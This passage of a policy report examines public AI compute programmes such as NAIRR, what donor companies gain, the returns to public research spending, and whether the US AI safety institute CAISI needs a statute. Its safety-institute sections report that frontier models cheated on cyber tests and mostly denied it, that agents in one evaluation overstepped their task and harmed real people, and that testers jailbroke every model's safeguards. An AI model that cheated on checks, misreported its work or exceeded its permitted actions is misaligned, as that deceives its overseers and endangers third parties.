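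CAISI also has to consider its access to future models. It has agreements with only five developers, and one that disliked a public report could offer less access next time without openly withdrawing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* noted in 2024 that a company faces no penalty for breaking a voluntary memorandum but would have faced one for violating the law California was then considering.

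The institutes can offer developers testing informed by intelligence agencies' knowledge of real attackers, which a private testing firm usually cannot. A developer may also want to tell customers that government experts have examined its model. Since the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June 2026, developers have had another reason to stay on good terms with the department. But CAISI cannot threaten to use those controls when a developer offers too little time for testing.

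### The charge that public compute subsidises its suppliers

Critics worry most about the companies that sell chips and cloud services. In comments to the NAIRR task force in 2021, two research organizations, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, argued that a national resource built on commercial clouds would strengthen the large technology companies it was supposed to counterbalance, because the government would pay those companies for computing and researchers would come to depend on their products.

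At NAIRR's present size, the money itself is probably a minor benefit to the largest suppliers. Nvidia's yearly revenue is more than $200 billion. Even if Congress funded the task force's full plan, at about $433 million a year, and all of it went to Nvidia, that revenue would rise by only about 0.2 per cent. Universities would also have bought some of the chips without NAIRR. The objection is stronger for gigafactories, where public funders could put €1 billion into one machine and most of it could go to a single chipmaker.

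Donations may benefit suppliers by getting researchers used to their products. Microsoft's credits pay only for Microsoft's services, and Nvidia's gift includes workshops on its software. A laboratory that spends a year building its programs around one company's tools is locked in to that supplier, because when the credits end it must pay the company or spend months rewriting the programs. Its students may also ask for the same tools at their next jobs, so a company could reasonably treat free credits as a marketing cost.

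The donors get good publicity too. Microsoft's *Broadening AI innovation* (2024) and NVIDIA's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot* both announced the companies' pledges on the day the pilot opened. This publicity costs taxpayers nothing and may encourage other donors. But NSF's list still describes many gifts as things companies "will" provide, so readers cannot tell which promises the companies have kept.

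Companies also helped shape the programme before they contributed to it. A member of the federal commission that proposed an early version of NAIRR wrote the Microsoft post, and a vice president of Google Cloud sat on the task force that designed NAIRR. Both had useful expertise, and a panel with no one from industry might have designed a programme that no company would join. But neither company was likely to favour a plan that left out commercial clouds.

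Government money can also threaten researchers' independence. Brandi Geurkink, who leads the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that publicly funded computing needs safeguards against political influence. NSF canceled grants in 2025, which supports her point. A researcher who can use both public machines and donated credits may be safer than one who relies on only one of them.

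#### What the companies offer in return

Supporters of these partnerships argue that companies can provide newer equipment sooner and at less public expense. Antypas called NAIRR's partnership model "VERY advantageous" because it gave researchers a much wider range of resources and expertise than public machines alone. Voltage Park's chips were much newer than Summit's, which is good evidence for the claim about newer equipment.

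The companies' contributions also save money, though less than their published values suggest. Even if the $80 million a year was worth only half that at market prices, it would still have exceeded NSF's $30 million. Congress could have funded the same computing but had not done so. Without donated credits, many of the researchers would probably have had a much smaller project or none.

#### Contract terms that would help

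Most of these worries are about the terms of a partnership, so officials could address them without giving up the contributions. The EU's gigafactory rules already include the audit and the proportional share of hours listed here.

| Worry | Contract term |
|---|---|
| Supplier lock-in | Let researchers use open software and export their data free for a year after the credits end; offer credits from at least two suppliers |
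| Inflated values | Report chip-hours delivered, and value them at the lowest price available to a similar customer |
| Publicity for unkept promises | Publish what each donor pledged and delivered every year |
| Sudden withdrawal | Require 12 months' notice and enough computing to finish approved projects |
| Donors choosing convenient projects | Have an independent panel rank proposals, and limit the donor to checking technical fit |
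| Donors suppressing results | Let donors check drafts for confidential information within 30 days, but give them no veto; allow researchers to test the donor's own products |
| Unequal use of shared machines | Tie each side's hours to its net costs, and publish a yearly audit |
| Capture of a safety institute | Guarantee a minimum testing period and a public summary of each test |

Officials can most easily insist on terms when a company needs something from them. A consortium that wants €1 billion for a gigafactory will probably accept an audit, and a chipmaker that wants to place a machine at a national laboratory can agree to publish its share of the machine's hours. A company that gives NAIRR free credits can take them elsewhere, so NSF has to decide which terms matter enough to risk losing the gift. CAISI has the hardest negotiation because it can't get the same model from another supplier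 if the developer refuses to let it publish a summary.

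## The argument for sustained public funding of research computing

Companies can stop donating computing whenever they like, so a programme that depends on them needs somewhere else to turn. NAIRR's supporters want the federal government to provide that security, and to promise it for long enough that researchers can plan around it. Their case rests on four premises:

1. Some valuable AI research needs more compute than universities can buy.
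2. Companies will not do or publish enough of this research, because much of the benefit goes to others.
3. Public provision gets the research done at a reasonable cost.
4. Interrupted funding wastes much of the value.

The first three premises would justify spending public money on research computing. Only the fourth is a reason to commit the money for several years, so a legislator could accept the others and still want to set the budget each year.

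### How many chips academics have

In April 2024, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues asked 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions what computing hardware they could use for a single experiment (*$100K or 100 Days*). The typical answer was four chips for a few days. Eighty-five per cent had no budget for cloud computing, and 41 per cent said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several servers. The survey went out through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so researchers unhappy with their computing resources may have been more likely to answer.

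*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study of publications, points the same way. The researchers identified 5,889 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers adapt, at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. They also surveyed 229 first authors. Accepted papers, including those from companies, used a median of four chips, but a few projects that used far more raised the mean to 46. Published figures tend to be too low. Where both the paper and its author gave a number, 46 per cent of authors said they had used more chips than they reported, often for experiments they left out.

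Many universities have larger shared machines. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*, a 2024 NSF workshop report, describes campus clusters with a few hundred data-centre chips, where researchers often face significant delays.

Companies have far more computing power for AI than governments and universities. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that companies' share of AI supercomputing power rose from under 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60 to 15 per cent. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Companies also produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts for 2025.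 Academia produced one, and the rest came from collaborations and other organizations.

Comparing who owns the machines overstates the gap somewhat, because academics can rent company machines through cloud services. But 85 per cent of respondents in Khandelwal's survey had no money to rent them.

### Whether small groups need more

Researchers at Georgetown's CSET doubt that chips are the main shortage. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports their 2022 survey of more than 500 AI researchers in the United States. Ninety per cent said talent had been very or extremely important to their most significant project, while 52 per cent said the same of large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would hire people first and about a fifth would buy computing first. Academics reported using about as many chip-hours as industry researchers on their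 most compute-intensive projects, although the academics' chips may have been slower.

These results are a good reason not to spend the whole budget on chips, but they don't refute the first premise. The survey predates the release of ChatGPT, and fewer than 2 per cent of the roughly 31,000 people on the contact list responded. Researchers who already used a lot of compute worried more about getting enough of it, and 76 per cent of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked computing. A survey of this kind also misses scientists who avoided a subject from the start because they knew they could not afford the computing.

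A second objection is that researchers can now do good work with other people's models. Hao and colleagues found that academics led 4,851 of the foundation-model papers in their collection, while companies led 1,425. They also found that researchers most often used Meta's downloadable Llama models. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests, although Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters.

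Training also takes less computing power than many academics assume. Khandelwal and colleagues timed individual training steps and calculated how long whole models would take to train with more efficient software. Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, originally took 64 chips three days to train. By their estimate, four chips could train it in 18 days, cutting the total from 192 chip-days to 72.

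The researchers with the most chips also do not necessarily write the most influential papers. For *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language technology. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that reported their hardware, the 20 per cent with the most computing capacity accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of the total capacity each year, but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations. After adjusting for factors such as topic and year, they found that ten times as much hardware was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking.

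Small groups can do good work, but they lack the computing power to answer some questions. By Khandelwal's estimates, training a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, would take 170 days on four A100 chips. A group can download a finished model and adapt it or look for flaws, but comparing training methods still takes several full training runs.

That kind of comparison can correct mistakes that affect a whole field. When OpenAI released CLIP, an influential image model, in 2021, researchers credited its success largely to a particular training objective. Later experiments showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues put the delay at three years and argue that researchers would correct such mistakes sooner if more groups could run these tests. The first premise therefore holds for research that involves training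 large models, or training many models to compare them, but most AI research needs much less computing.

### Why companies might do too little

A spillover is economists' term for a benefit that reaches people who did not pay for it. Suppose an experiment costs a company $1 million and shows how every developer can train models more cheaply. The finding is worth $5 million to the field but only $600,000 to the company. The company would lose $400,000, so it probably won't run the experiment, even though the field as a whole would gain a net $4 million. The Progressive Policy Institute, a centre-left think tank that opposes cuts to federal research, argues that spillovers often make long-term research too risky for private companies.

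Even when a company does the work, it may not publish the details. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and made that code fully open source for only four. Several leading developers also withhold the size of their models and training data.

Terence Kealey, a biochemist associated with the libertarian Cato Institute, has long rejected the general argument for public research funding. In *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research* (1996), he argued that companies fund basic science because they need their own scientists to understand and copy other people's discoveries, and that government money tends to displace private money. Some publication data support him. In Hao's collection, Google and Microsoft each published more foundation-model papers than any university.

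But those companies choose what to publish, and a paper without its code or data may be hard for others to check. They also have little reason to pay for a careful test that might show their product works for a different reason than they thought, or hardly works at all. The second premise is most convincing for replication, independent criticism and tools that everyone can use, and weakest for methods that improve a company's next model, which companies will pay for without public help.

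### What public research spending returns

The most ambitious recent estimate of the returns to public research and development (R&D) comes from Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), *The Returns to Government R&D*, revised in December 2025. Governments often change research budgets because of the economy, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore read budget documents, committee reports and news coverage on 257 large changes in research appropriations at five federal agencies since 1947. They set aside 46 that responded to short-term economic conditions, such as the 2009 stimulus, and tracked what happened after the other 211.

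Business productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) hardly changed for several years after an increase in nondefence research, then rose gradually, with clear gains after 8 to 15 years. Defence research showed little evidence of similar gains, possibly because much of it is secret.

To turn this into a rate of return, they treat past research as a stock of capital that loses value over time. The return is the percentage by which output rises when the stock grows by 1 per cent, divided by the size of the stock as a share of output. The first number is about 0.06 for nondefence research, and the stock averaged about 3.9 per cent of GDP, so a rough version of the calculation is:

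0.06 ÷ 0.039 ≈ 1.5

Each extra dollar of research capital would add about $1.50 to output each year once the effects arrived. The full estimates of this return range from 140 to 210 per cent.

*Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D* (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods used by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on the economy and the budget. One treats research as a stock of capital, much as Fieldhouse and Mertens do. The other estimates what the people employed and trained with research money add to the economy. The CBO researchers applied both methods to an extra $30 billion a year in federal R&D funding for ten years.

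The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) reports estimates that each federal dollar would add $3.57 to GDP over 30 years if the government borrowed the money, or $3.82 if it raised taxes or cut other spending. Both figures are present values, which give less weight to later gains. Federal taxes take roughly a sixth of GDP, so $3.57 of extra output would bring in about 60 cents of revenue. On that rough calculation, the spending would help the economy but would not raise enough revenue to cover its cost.

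Other advocates use different figures. *How Reducing Federal R&D Reduces GDP Growth* (2025), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank that opposes research cuts, gives a range of 30 to 100 per cent for the returns to R&D and calls the academic literature inconclusive. James Pethokoukis, who writes for the market-minded American Enterprise Institute, cites an estimate of $5 in benefits for each dollar. His support shows that not everyone who favours free markets shares Kealey's view.

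| Source | What the estimate covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | US government nondefence research since the Second World War | 140 to 210 per cent a year |
| Campbell and colleagues | An extra $30 billion a year of federal nondefence research for ten years | $3.57 to $3.82 of GDP per dollar over 30 years |
| ITIF | Range in the academic literature on R&D | 30 to 100 per cent |
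| AEI | R&D investment in general | $5 in benefits per dollar |

These numbers measure different things, so the highest is not necessarily the most optimistic. For example, an annual return of 140 per cent that begins after a decade is hard to compare with a total over 30 years.

Some of the benefit also goes abroad. In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) estimate that the worldwide return to American nondefence research is about twice the domestic return, and that most of the foreign response occurs outside the OECD, a group of mainly rich countries. This strengthens the argument that private investors will put too little into research, but it is in tension with one of the political arguments for NAIRR. Senator Todd Young, a sponsor of the CREATE AI Act, said the United States "cannot cede leadership in AI development to China", according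 to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. China is outside the OECD, and its scientists can read the research that NAIRR's users publish.

### Do the estimates apply to computing?

Nobody has measured the return on publicly funded computing time, and there are reasons not to apply the general estimates for public R&D to it. Fieldhouse and Mertens studied increases in nondefence R&D funding, but most of that extra money went to NASA, followed by the National Institutes of Health, with a smaller share for NSF. The official statistics they used also count major research facilities and equipment mostly as ordinary structures and equipment rather than research capital, so their estimated return would largely exclude a public supercomputer.

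The CBO researchers' accounts are more relevant because they include equipment. The researchers estimate that 54 per cent of federal spending on nondefence research pays for labour and 46 per cent for everything else, including supplies and buildings. NAIRR's mix is quite different, since it provides computing but no salaries for researchers. The value of an extra chip depends on who is waiting to use it. A laboratory with three capable students and a long queue for four chips could gain a great deal, while one with no students would gain nothing.

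Still, spending on research computing could be worthwhile even if its return were below average. If the average research dollar adds $3.57 to GDP, a dollar spent on computing would add as much as it cost even if it were only 28 per cent as productive. That leaves a wide margin for error, but the general estimates cannot show whether a government would do better to fund computing or graduate fellowships.

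### The objection from scale

Public programmes have little computing power compared with what companies have built. CSET estimated that the first six public machines in the NAIRR pilot had the combined power of about 5,000 H100 chips, and the pilot received only part of their time. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, over 3,000 times as much. The world total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a pool that stayed the same size would lose about 70 per cent of its share each year.

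This is a convincing objection to using NAIRR to compete with OpenAI or Google. It is much weaker if the aim is to help academics, because NAIRR should then be compared with what they already have. Five thousand chips would double the resources of 1,250 groups with four chips each. The objection still counts against some of the grander claims about public computing, including that it can spread control over the most advanced AI beyond a few companies, because a pool that serves hundreds of small projects will not do that.

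### Old chips and overlapping programmes

Chips date quickly, but academics can make good use of chips that companies would consider old. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, and Chen and colleagues found that chips of its generation were still the most common in language-technology papers in 2025. They also found that citations and awards were more consistently associated with the number of chips a paper used than with how new the chips were.

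Hao and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Citations were more closely related to total computing speed than to the number of chips. Chen's study adjusts for more of the differences between papers, such as their topics, so it probably deserves more weight. Neither study shows what would happen if the same group got newer chips. The safest conclusion is that a public pool needs some recent hardware for demanding work but does not need to replace everything every two years.

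NAIRR may also duplicate some of the Energy Department's work, but it still has people to serve whom the department may not reach. The department has long let university scientists compete for time on its largest supercomputers, and it is now putting more money into AI through the Genesis Mission. In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) describe a $293 million Genesis competition that opened in March 2026 with a first deadline about six weeks later. They worry that such short deadlines favour universities with established teams and plenty of administrative staff. A small college that wants its first hundred hours of computing is unlikely to enter.

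NAIRR overlaps more closely with ACCESS, another NSF programme, which allocates time on university supercomputers. ACCESS already accepts both small, quickly approved requests and large competitive ones, and has served more than 2,000 institutions. Its current award ends in 2027, when NSF could combine the two programmes' applications and user support. This would save money and spare researchers from learning two systems, but Allen and Taufer worry that computing research outside AI might lose out.

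### Whether public demand crowds out other buyers

Crowding out happens when government spending displaces private spending. By funding research computing, the government might compete with companies for chips, researchers or borrowed money.

Chips are scarce. In a survey by the consultancy Futurum Group, described in *Chip Supply Is the Greatest Barrier to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), 26 per cent of decision-makers called supply their biggest constraint. But even the task force's full plan for NAIRR would cost only 0.1 per cent as much each year as four large technology companies spent on capital projects in 2025, so it would hardly affect prices. The greater effect is that of prices on researchers. According to StoreHub (2026), a project on research data storage, a record rise in memory and storage prices in 2025 and 2026 is widening the gap between what academics can afford and frontier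 research systems.

Competition for people is a more serious concern. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee found that federal research spending raised scientists' pay because the number of scientists could not grow quickly. Some of the money therefore bought the same work at a higher price, and companies had to pay scientists more too. If talent is scarcer than compute, as the CSET survey suggests, spending on salaries would run into this problem sooner than spending on chips, unless the money also trained new researchers.

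Government borrowing can also reduce private investment. The CBO estimates that each dollar adds about 7 per cent less to GDP if the government borrows it than if it finds the money elsewhere in the budget. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that companies' own research spending rose after increases in public research, though only slightly for nondefence work. This is evidence against Kealey's claim that public money mainly displaces private money, at least in the country as a whole.

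### What NAIRR's project counts can show

NAIRR's counts of projects and states show that many people want computing and that NSF can deliver it, but not how many of those projects would have gone ahead anyway on a campus cluster, with donated credits or with a smaller model. To find out, NSF would need to compare NAIRR users with similar people who did not get access.

NSF could measure fairly cheaply how much its computing contributes to research. Suppose reviewers rate 100 proposals as almost equally good and NSF has enough computing for 50. It could choose the 50 by lottery, then check two years later what each group had produced. If 40 of the winners and 30 of the losers had published their planned research, NSF should credit the computing with about ten projects, not all 40. The losers would be no worse off than they are now, because reviewers already have to turn down some good proposals.

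In *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (2026), Larry Klosowski, who founded an AI infrastructure project, argues that NSF should start with a small round of shared projects. He wants it to publish what they cost, and which of them gained access to computing or data they needed, before it expands the programme. The lack of evidence extends well beyond NAIRR. The Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* on the returns to research warns that the field still cannot answer basic questions about what the money produces "compared to what alternative". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also notes a lack of evidence on feasible ways to narrow the divide in AI research.

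The number of states also doesn't show who gets most of the computing. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71 per cent of the users of NSF's national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Those universities have many of the country's AI researchers, so some concentration is natural. But if NAIRR follows the same pattern, it will do more to help good laboratories grow than to bring in new ones. NSF could settle this by publishing the chip-hours used by each type of institution.

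So the third premise is plausible but unproven. Public computing reaches people who have little computing of their own, and it costs little compared with industry spending or the federal research budget. It is still unknown whether it produces more research than NSF would get by spending the same money on people.

### Steady funding or yearly review

The case for steady funding is strongest where the government has already bought a machine. The 1,000-chip cluster in the earlier comparison of buying and renting cost $40 million for a four-year life and about $7.5 million a year to run. Cutting its operating money for a year would save at most $7.5 million and lose a quarter of the machine's useful life, worth $10 million at the purchase price. The government would probably also lose the ten specialists who ran it, since they could easily find work in industry.

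Research careers are slow to recover too. A doctoral student who loses access to computing in the third year may have to choose a different thesis. The productivity gains in Fieldhouse and Mertens's data took 8 to 15 years to appear, so legislators who cut a research budget will probably have left office before anyone can see the effect.

Short gaps do less damage than this suggests, however. Hao and colleagues found that the median project in their survey took 123 days, so most could start and finish within one year's budget. NSF also spends less than 20 per cent of an appropriation for its basic research in the first year, according to the CBO researchers, and takes about seven years in all to spend the full amount. A shortfall in one year's appropriation therefore affects many laboratories gradually.

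A steady total budget does not guarantee steady support for researchers either. Allen and Taufer report that NSF's funding held level in FY2025, but the number of new grants it made fell by about 20 per cent and the share of successful applications dropped from 26 to 19 per cent.

Fiscal conservatives in the Trump administration have wanted to go well beyond yearly review. For FY2026 the White House budget office, under Russell Vought, sought deep cuts that Congress mostly rejected. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, NSF's statistical agency, calculates that the request would have reduced funding for general science and basic research by 31 per cent and for defence research by 3 per cent. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) found that recent efforts to reduce the deficit mostly cut defence research and spared nondefence research. They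 warn that doing the opposite, as the FY2026 request would have done, could harm productivity more. They also estimate that fully funding the research increases in the CHIPS and Science Act would raise US productivity by 0.2 to 0.4 per cent after seven years or more.

Flexibility and oversight are better arguments for yearly review than the wish to spend less. Computing changes so fast that a five-year plan can commit the government to the wrong hardware, as happened when Intel phased out the chips used in Britain's Dawn supercomputer. Legislators who promise the money in advance also lose their easiest way to make an agency publish its results, and NAIRR has not yet published its most important ones.

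Congress could get most of the benefit of both approaches by treating running costs and new purchases differently. When it buys a machine, it could also provide the money to staff and power it for its whole working life, so that a late budget never leaves good chips idle. Each new purchase would still need its own vote, and by then NSF should be able to show who used the previous machine and what they could not have done without it.

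## The argument for a permanent safety institute with a statutory mandate

Supporters of a safety institute want it to have a statutory mandate as well as funding, so that only another act can remove its duties or powers. Without that protection, officials could stop it publishing or ignore it when making decisions, leaving it useless even with its whole budget. A supercomputer has less need of a mandate because it stays useful to researchers as long as somebody pays for its power and staff.

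Advocates of a permanent institute argue that governments need technical knowledge of frontier models that does not come from the seller, and that companies, contractors and private evaluators cannot supply all of it. They also argue that officials can sideline or close a public body that has no statute, and that a statute would prevent this. The evidence of the need for a public institute is good, but the evidence that a statute would protect it is much weaker, at least for the kind of statute now before Congress.

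### What government testers have found

UK AISI has published the most detailed record of any institute, and its most striking results are on hacking. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and half of them by late 2025.

The institute also measures the length of the hacking tasks a model can finish alone. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. The length nearly triples in a year at the first rate and grows almost sixfold at the second. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. The tests cover a narrow set of tasks, so the trend may not hold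 for hacking in general.

In biology and chemistry, the testers compared models with people who had doctorates or similar experience. These experts scored 38 per cent on biology questions and 48 per cent on chemistry questions. AISI found that models have far surpassed them in biology and are catching up fast in chemistry, though answering questions is easier than doing laboratory work.

Safeguards have improved too. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that finding a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, took the institute's staff minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one. But they still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

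Some of these findings are useful to officials. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are now four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A developer can withdraw a closed model or block a user, but can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. So when a closed model shows a new ability to break into hospital computers, a health ministry has perhaps half a year to secure them before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

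If a government commissioned a study like this once a year instead of keeping a permanent staff, the findings could be out of date for months. The estimated doubling time fell by 40 per cent in three months, so a minister who relied on a report from November 2025 would have planned for most of 2026 with the wrong figure.

The government's need for information is a reason to pay for testers, but officials may not take their findings into account. CAISI's tests of Mythos, for example, apparently had little influence on the decision to block it.

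### Could companies or private evaluators do the work?

Developers know their own models best, because they have the training data, the internal logs and far more engineers than any institute. But they have an obvious interest in the test results, and they see mainly their own products. In July 2026 UK AISI reported on how five frontier models behaved in cyber tests. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). One company could have found this in its own model, but showing that the problem was general took an outsider with access to several models.

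OpenAI and Anthropic credited vulnerabilities to UK AISI in their 2026 system cards, which is better evidence that outside testers are useful. Both companies had tested those models themselves, so the institute either found flaws they had missed or confirmed ones they thought worth publishing. They credited none to CAISI, which is a reason to doubt that every government tester would be as useful. A small, poorly funded institute may add little to what the developer already knows.

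Private evaluators are a more serious alternative. They can hire without civil service rules, and some have been ahead of governments. METR, a nonprofit evaluator in California, published a similar measure of task length for software work in March 2025, eight months before UK AISI's November estimate for cyber tasks. But private evaluators depend on developers for access at least as much as an institute does, and most cannot use secret intelligence about how real attackers work. A government also has less reason to trust an evaluator that hopes for more business from the company it tested.

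One model can raise cyber, biological and nuclear concerns at once, so if agencies divided all the testing, each would see only its own part. Someone also has to explain the results to people without security clearances. Other agencies could still do the classified work. The National Security Agency knows more about cyber operations than CAISI does, and the Energy Department has the people who design nuclear weapons. In 2025 Anthropic worked directly with the department's nuclear security arm to build a filter for dangerous questions about weapons. In November 2024 the American institute set up a task force with several other departments to combine their expertise, which seems a better use of specialists than making each department negotiate separately with five developers.

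Government testers also make mistakes. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone well beyond their task and acted against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By 1 October it could resume most of its work.

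The incident counts against relying on a single tester, public or private, because if that tester pauses, nobody is left to do the work. It also suggests that Congress has overlooked a duty to keep the tests themselves safe. The CAISI bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists many things for the center to test but contains no rule on how to do so safely. Overall, the evidence supports a public tester working beside private ones, with enough money to find what they and the developers miss.

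### Why Britain's institute has more influence

The third step of the argument is true in that officials can sideline a body that has no statute, as American officials did in 2026. But UK AISI has no statute either, and the Treasury announced an extra £120 million for it three months after it lost its parent department in July 2026. The lack of a statute therefore cannot explain why the two institutes fared differently.

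Part of the reason is money. According to Transformer, UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so Britain spends nearly twice as much per employee. The extra money probably goes to computing, contractors and better pay. In statements that Senator Young's office collected, the Software & Information Industry Association claims that UK AISI has ten times CAISI's staff, which is hard to reconcile with Transformer's figure. CAISI's technical staff is small, but Transformer describes it as among the strongest in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models.

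But money cannot explain the events of 2026. By the time officials told CAISI to pause its public reports, its standing with the people above it had changed, though its budget had not fallen.

Access to ministers seems to matter more here. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, so a worrying result can reach the top of the government the same day. In Washington, the Treasury Secretary, the national cyber director and several White House aides were involved in the discussion of Mythos. CAISI's director held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday, according to Transformer, but others decided what to do.

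Money and staff probably determine how much an institute finds, and access determines whether anyone acts on it. A statute does not supply money, staff or access, but it would be most valuable in a country where access has disappeared, because it would set a minimum that an unfriendly official could not take away. UK AISI has not yet had to work under an unfriendly government, so the British case is weaker evidence against a mandate than it first appears.

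### Which events of 2026 the bill would have prevented

According to Transformer's analysis, writing CAISI into law would help protect it from political influence. The events of 2026 can be used to test whether that claim holds for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee approved in June.

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the repair of security flaws. The Commerce and Homeland Security Departments took part, but the announcement did not mention CAISI, according to *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site.

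The clause numbers in the table come from the bill as introduced. The committee's version has the same rules on the center's name, its place in policy discussions and its freedom to publish.

| Event in 2026 | Closest clause | Would the bill have forbidden it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Commerce Department replaces Collin Burns within days (April) | (b): the Secretary appoints a qualified director | No. The director has no fixed term |
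| The department removes its web page on testing agreements (May) | None | No |
| The department blocks Mythos and Fable, apparently with little regard to CAISI's tests (June) | (c)(3): the director joins White House processes on AI policy | No. The director could have spoken, but not voted |
| President Trump gives the measurement of cyber abilities to three other agencies (June) | (c)(3) | Probably not |
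| Officials pause CAISI's public reports (June) | (c)(5): the director "may" publish | Probably not |
| The White House leaves CAISI out of Gold Eagle (July) | (c)(3) | Perhaps, if Gold Eagle counts as AI policy |
| CAISI has no permanent director (from July) | (b): the Secretary appoints a director within three months of enactment | Only if the vacancy was for the first director |
| Trump changes the center's name (September) | (a)(1): the name | Yes |
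| The White House asks CAISI staff to report to it informally (autumn) | (c)(3): the director may send assessments to two White House offices | No |

The bill would clearly have stopped only the change of name, which did the least harm.

The pause in reports is the closest case. Because clause (c)(5) leaves publication to the director, a determined director could have argued that the national cyber director had no say in it. But the Commerce Secretary could then have replaced that director.

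The right to join policy discussions is also limited to processes that the Executive Office of the President convenes. Trump's June order gave the work on cyber abilities to the Treasury and two security agencies, none of which belongs to that office. The director would have a stronger claim to a place in the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in the autumn to coordinate federal AI policy, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026).

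#### Stronger wording, and whether it would hold

Congress could fix some of this with a few sentences of law. If CAISI had to publish a summary of each evaluation within 90 days, with secret details in a separate annex for Congress, a general pause would break the law once the first deadline passed. If the Secretary had to give Congress written reasons for removing a director, the department could not have dropped Burns without an official explanation.

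Recent US experience suggests that even strong statutory wording may offer limited protection. President Kennedy created the US Agency for International Development by executive order in 1961, and Congress put it into statute in 1998. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled most of its programmes and moved what remained into the State Department, although no act had abolished the agency. The law also requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving that notice. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them.

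A statute would still make interference politically riskier, because officials who closed CAISI would be openly defying Congress instead of reorganizing an office. As introduced, the bill also requires a yearly report to two committees on the center's budget, goals and measures of success, so legislators would not have to rely on the press to learn that its work had changed. Scientists choosing between CAISI and a company might also be more willing to join a center that Congress had promised to keep for several years. The fourth step of the argument is therefore true only in a modest form, because the bill would make CAISI hard to abolish but almost as easy for officials to ignore as before.

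### Duties that go out of date

Some people who accept that governments need testers still oppose a detailed mandate, because AI develops faster than legislators act. The bill lists seven security threats for CAISI to work on, including tampering with models and tricking them with hidden instructions. It does not list AI agents going beyond their instructions, which caused the most alarming incidents of the summer of 2026. The committee had to add work on agents by amendment.

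If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every eight months, it would grow about 180-fold over the five-year life of the bill. If it doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow about 7,000-fold. Neither rate is likely to continue for that long, but even the slower one would make some of today's tests pointless.

Computing thresholds can become outdated as AI methods change. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the amount of computing in a model's training to decide which developers had to report to the government. Companies then found that they could make models much more capable by letting them compute for longer before answering, which the threshold did not count.

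Careful drafting can deal with most of this objection. The bill directs the center to define the systems it covers and lets it update the definition, and the bill's list of threats is only a set of examples. The director can also assess any AI system he or she considers relevant. The most important duties, such as testing important models and reporting the results to Congress, don't depend on a particular technology. However, leaving more to the director's discretion makes an act less binding on a director who would rather do nothing.

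### Would a mandate lead to licensing?

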